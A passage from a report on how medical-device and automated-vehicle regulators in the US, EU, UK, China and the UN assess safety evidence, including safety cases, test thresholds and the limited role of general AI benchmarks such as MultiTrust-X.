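The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two risk scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would place the same device at the same level. It objects to broad claims of "competency" and asks the FDA to test the specific tasks a device will perform. On this point, industry wants evidence even less like a general benchmark score than the evidence the FDA proposes.

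Lenz sees little new in the two stages, which correspond to what device engineers already call verification (checking that the product meets its specification) and validation (checking that it meets users' needs). Lenz's more serious objection is that the paper does not explain how to write a specification for software whose outputs vary. Without a specification, a company has no clear basis for its pass marks.

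Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that organisations representing healthcare providers argue developers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best placed to evaluate their own products. Developers know their models best, but they could not detect many of the failures described earlier without data from hospitals, because those failures depended on local patients and staff. Similar disagreements arose when the FDA requested views on monitoring in 2025. Patients asked for stronger reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to use its existing rules, MedTech Dive reported.

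### Rules in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs review by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government to assess products. The manufacturer must produce a clinical evaluation for the device's intended purpose and keep it up to date after sale. EU guidance divides the evidence for software into three parts: whether the output is meaningfully linked to the patient's condition, whether the software calculates that output correctly, and whether it gives clinically useful results in the intended patients. A general benchmark score could at most help show that the software calculates its output correctly.

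The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes medical devices that a notified body must assess. Companies must manage risks, use suitable and representative data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. They must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it does not make any particular benchmark compulsory.

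The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. As adopted in 2024, the Act would apply them from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed that most of them should no longer apply directly to medical devices. Neither proposal would remove the need for a clinical evaluation under the device rules.

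The UK's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), still works from regulations made in 2002. These put some medical software in the lowest risk class, where a company can declare that its own product complies. The MHRA plans to move much of this software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts many devices with EU certification, so companies can often use the same evidence in both markets.

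The MHRA has been working out evidence requirements for newer kinds of AI one product at a time. Its AI Airlock, which began in 2024, lets companies and regulators examine how to test a product before deciding what rules should apply. One of the first products was Philips software that drafts the concluding section of a radiology report. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

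Regulators are also trying to align their approaches. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) covers AI devices from development through use. If regulators agree on common tests, a company could reuse its results in several countries, but each regulator would still need to know whether those results apply to its own patients and hospitals.

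## What evidence do vehicle regulators rely on?

In Europe and a growing number of other places, a company has to convince an authority that its automated vehicle is safe before selling it. US federal regulators mostly step in afterwards, when a vehicle appears to have a defect. Both systems rely on evidence about the whole vehicle, though much of it comes from the manufacturer. Neither requires a score on a general safety benchmark.

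### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

The US uses self-certification, in which a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets federal standards and can sell it without prior government approval. EU countries, the UK and Japan use type approval, in which an authority has an example of the vehicle tested and must approve the design before sale.

| | US self-certification | European type approval |
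|---|---|---|
| Who decides before sale that the vehicle complies? | The manufacturer | A government authority |
| When does the regulator examine the driving software? | Usually after a suspected defect | Before sale, and again if problems appear |
| What is its main power? | Forcing a recall | Refusing or withdrawing approval |

### What US federal standards leave out

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lights and airbags. Many are decades old and assume a human driver, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA is now removing requirements that make no sense without a human driver. In March it proposed exempting vehicles without manual controls from the requirement for a gear display (NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped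 Vehicles*) and from the rules on defrosting and wiping the windscreen. It has also started work on dropping the brake pedal requirement while keeping the required stopping distances, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

These changes make it easier to sell a car with no steering wheel, but they add no test of whether its software can recognise a cyclist. An ordinary car with driving software can already meet every federal standard without any authority examining how the software drives.

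Automatic emergency braking is a partial exception. A 2024 rule will require new cars to brake for pedestrians in daylight and in the dark, although Sidley reports that NHTSA plans to change the first compliance date and the testing. The rule covers only one emergency manoeuvre.

NHTSA handles most other software failures through its authority over safety defects. It can investigate any vehicle that may pose an unreasonable safety risk, demand the company's data and order a recall, whether or not the vehicle breaks a specific standard. Waymo's recalls over school buses and floodwater were made under this authority. The evidence is usually a series of incidents, so the public has already encountered the fault by the time NHTSA acts.

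The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes many similar bills, some of which would also reform the exemptions that carmakers need for unusual designs.

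### California's permits

States decide who may operate on their roads, and California requires more than the federal government does. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers.

To deploy its cars, a company must define where and when they can drive themselves, confirm that they cannot do so outside those conditions, and summarise its testing. It must also carry insurance and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the vehicles. Most of the evidence again comes from the company, because the state does not run its own driving test on each car.

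California's main advantage over the federal system is speed, because it can suspend or restrict a permit without first proving a defect as federal law defines it. It did this with Cruise in 2023 and with Waymo's freeway driving this November. A law passed in 2024 also lets police, from July 2026, issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices could record failures that never lead to a crash.

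### The United Nations rules, step by step

In June, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global requirements for fully automated driving. Their central test is that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A company assembles its evidence in roughly this order:

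1. **Safety management audit.** Auditors check how the company finds hazards, approves software changes and responds to incidents. This is a check on the organisation, since a car that drives well today may get a bad update next month.
2. **Safety case.** The company sets out why the system is safe in the conditions it is designed for, known as its operational design domain. These include the types of road, the weather, the light and the other traffic.
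3. **Track tests.** The vehicle meets staged hazards, such as a dummy pedestrian, that would be too dangerous to create in traffic. Simulation can add many variations, provided the company shows that the simulator is credible.
4. **Real-road tests.** The vehicle drives in ordinary traffic, where other people behave in ways that nobody has scripted.
5. **In-service monitoring.** After launch, the company must investigate and report safety-relevant events and use them to update its list of hazards. An on-board recorder stores data on what the system did.

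The rules include few numbers. Sidley quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision" but finds no quantitative performance thresholds in the January draft. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on the audit, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Assessors choose their confirmatory tests partly based on the claims in the company's safety case, and a proposed explanation of the rules would let them run some of those tests in simulation (GlobalAutoRegs).

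The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which the United States and China helped to write. It does not change national law by itself. Under NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, or to explain in writing why it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the regulation into federal rules.

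The other text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals and is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the new rules would take effect in about a month, but the United Nations' (2026) formal notification of 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027.

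### The EU's numbers

The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), cover vehicles that operate in a set area, on a set route or in a car park. They require the same general kinds of evidence as the UN text, with more detail. Authorities check the safety case through spot checks and tests, and simulation cannot replace the required physical tests. The certificate for the company's safety management lasts at most three years.

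The regulation suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, although a company can justify a different measure. At an average of 30 mph, that is about 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the US human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Showing it directly, with 95% confidence and no deaths, would take

3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

A fleet of 1,500 cars driving ten hours a day would need about five and a half years to test whether the target is met. No company can do that before approval, so the target is useful only as part of a longer argument that combines analysis, tests and data from similar vehicles.

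Under these rules, the company must show that its system performs well on average and that it does not raise the risk above that of human driving in any safety-relevant type of situation. The second requirement would matter for a fleet like Waymo's, which has a low crash rate but has repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

The EU still limits most driverless models to 1,500 registrations a year per type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited registrations possible only for automated valet parking, at up to 30 km/h. In tests of these parking systems, a car must stop for the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user it can detect. The manufacturer specifies that size. The approval authority sets the pass marks and can demand extra scenarios.

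EU approval alone does not let a company run a service. Member states add their own limits on operating the vehicles (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

### The UK and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a national scheme for authorising vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The government must write safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". A named company, not the passenger, is responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with a separate permit scheme for earlier passenger pilots.

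The British "careful and competent" standard is stricter than matching the average human driver. Crash statistics for human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi could have a lower crash rate than human drivers overall and still drive worse than a careful person. Waymo's published comparisons use the crash rates of human drivers in general. These comparisons are good evidence that its cars improve on current traffic, but they do not establish that the cars meet the British standard.

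China is writing mandatory standards for systems that ask a driver to take over when necessary (Level 3) and systems that need no driver within set conditions (Level 4). According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), these will build on the UN text and add more detailed technical requirements. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that by June China had drafted its standard and sent it for approval. The draft includes standardised test scenarios, so it may leave companies less freedom than the UN rules to choose how they prove safety.

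### What goes into a safety case

A safety case breaks one large claim, such as "this robotaxi is acceptably safe in central Phoenix", into smaller claims that evidence can support. It also states the assumptions behind them, such as a maximum speed. Three documents help companies write safety cases.

UL 4600, a standard from the US safety organisation UL, covers the whole safety case, meaning the argument that an autonomous product is safe. It lists topics the safety case must address, including maintenance and the behaviour of people around the vehicle, but sets no pass mark for driving. It also requires independent assessment and measures that would reveal after launch if an assumption was wrong.

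ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A camera facing low sun may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers try to make the known hazardous situations safe and search for unknown ones through analysis, varied tests and driving. The EU regulation has a similar category, "operational safety", which includes missed detections and the effects of fog, rain and sunlight.

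ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, requires developers of AI components to specify what a component must do, show that its training and test data suit that purpose, and analyse how its errors could lead to harm. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is an earlier and less settled type of document than a full ISO standard.

None of the three certifies that a vehicle is safe. A company can follow all of them and still have a poor argument or too little evidence.

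### One claim: stopping for a pedestrian at night

The EU regulation requires cars travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who is crossing an unlit road at night at 5 km/h or less.

It also sets a minimum time to collision, measured when someone enters the car's path, above which the car must avoid hitting them. The regulation's figures follow this formula:

minimum time = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

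Here v is the car's approach speed, β its braking deceleration (6 m/s²), ρ the delay before it brakes (0.1 seconds) and τ the time it takes to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the minimum is 1.64 seconds, during which the car would travel about 27 metres at that speed. The requirement applies only if the pedestrian was visible at least 0.72 seconds before that point, when the car was about 39 metres away. It applies in all environmental conditions, including darkness.

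If the car recognises the pedestrian half a second too late, it travels another 8.3 metres before braking and hits them at about 36 km/h. So the company needs evidence about distance and timing as well as recognition. The table is our example of how the company might divide the claim.

| Smaller claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The company has identified what makes pedestrians hard to see | Hazard analysis covering dark clothing, glare, rain and dirty lenses |
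| The training and test data are suitable | Counts of night images by distance, clothing, posture and type of person |
| The system detects pedestrians early enough | Detection distances on recorded night drives that were not used in training |
| The car stops in time | Track tests with a moving dummy, some of them witnessed by the authority |
| It also stops in conditions the track tests did not cover | Simulation checked against those track tests |
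| It responds safely when it cannot see well | Tests with blocked or dazzled cameras |
| The claim still holds in daily use | Reports of collisions, near misses and late braking |

Each type of evidence has gaps that another has to cover. For instance, twenty perfect runs on a track are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 14%, so track tests alone are not enough to support a safety claim.

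A VLM benchmark could fit in the third row if a VLM helps to detect pedestrians. The company would have to test the version in the car on night images from the car's own cameras. A driving suite such as AutoTrust, which includes night scenes, would be closer to that test than MultiTrust-X, but both score written answers, not detection distance. Either benchmark could still expose a problem. If the VLM gave the same answers with a black image, as some models did on DriveBench, the company would have good reason to doubt that the VLM was using the camera.

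A bad result is therefore more useful here than a good one. If the model recognized people poorly at night, that would cast doubt on the claim until the company explained the result, but a high score would still leave most of the table empty. The model's scores for refusing harmful requests or keeping passwords secret would be irrelevant to the claim.

### Who checks the company's evidence?

The main weakness of a safety case is that its author wants it to succeed. An official inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and that those involved had treated it largely as paperwork. A car company could also miss dangers by looking mainly for evidence that supports its claims. It could also deliberately mislead a regulator, as Cruise did when it filed a false crash report.

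Supporters of the approach answer that outsiders can check the argument. EU authorities run their own tests, UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, and the UK's Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information. EU rules also require the on-board recorder to identify the software version for each event it logs. An investigator could then link a failure to a particular update, which outside researchers in the United States often cannot do. These safeguards make deception harder, but spot checks cover only a small part of the evidence.

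Simulators are another weak point, especially for rare events such as collisions. The EU requires companies to compare simulated results with physical tests, and the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published guidance on judging whether a simulator is credible. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, UN experts discussing virtual tests for vehicle rules in general have not yet agreed on how to define levels of credibility or how large a safety margin to allow for uncertainty.

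The lack of fixed thresholds is more contested. Without them, two authorities could reach different decisions from similar evidence. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor at the University of Warwick, however, welcomes rules that do not depend on a particular technology or use in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The AAMVA (2026), which represents North American motor vehicle administrators, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. Flexible rules have a practical advantage because developers can tune a system to pass a fixed list of scenarios, much as a model can learn a public benchmark. The best arrangement is probably a mix of fixed tests that every vehicle must pass and tests that the company cannot predict.

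The FIA supports the UN rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them a beginning and not the "definitive validation of this technology". In October, the European Commission proposed that companies have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs). Thousands of cars running the same update can all start making the same mistake on the same day, which rarely happens with human drivers.

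### Does any regulator use a general safety suite?

No vehicle regulator in the United States, the EU, the UK or China appears to require a general safety benchmark such as MultiTrust-X or to accept its score as proof that a vehicle is safe. The UN rules don't either. A company could include a score in its safety case, but it would have to explain which claim the score supports and why the result applies to the system in the car.

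UN experts are also drafting guidance on AI in vehicles, and the evidence under discussion is specific to driving. One proposal would add scenario coverage, or how fully tests cover the situations a vehicle may encounter, as a source of evidence for AI systems (GlobalAutoRegs).

The EU's AI Act does not directly change the evidence vehicle regulators rely on. Under the Act, AI that performs a safety function in a vehicle can be classed as high-risk, but vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval laws are exempt from most of the resulting duties. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Type approval could therefore eventually impose duties on carmakers similar to those for medical devices.

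The Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the duty to evaluate those with "systemic risk", still apply to the developer of a VLM even if a carmaker later builds on it. The developer must also tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. A carmaker could use this information to decide what to test in its own retrained version.
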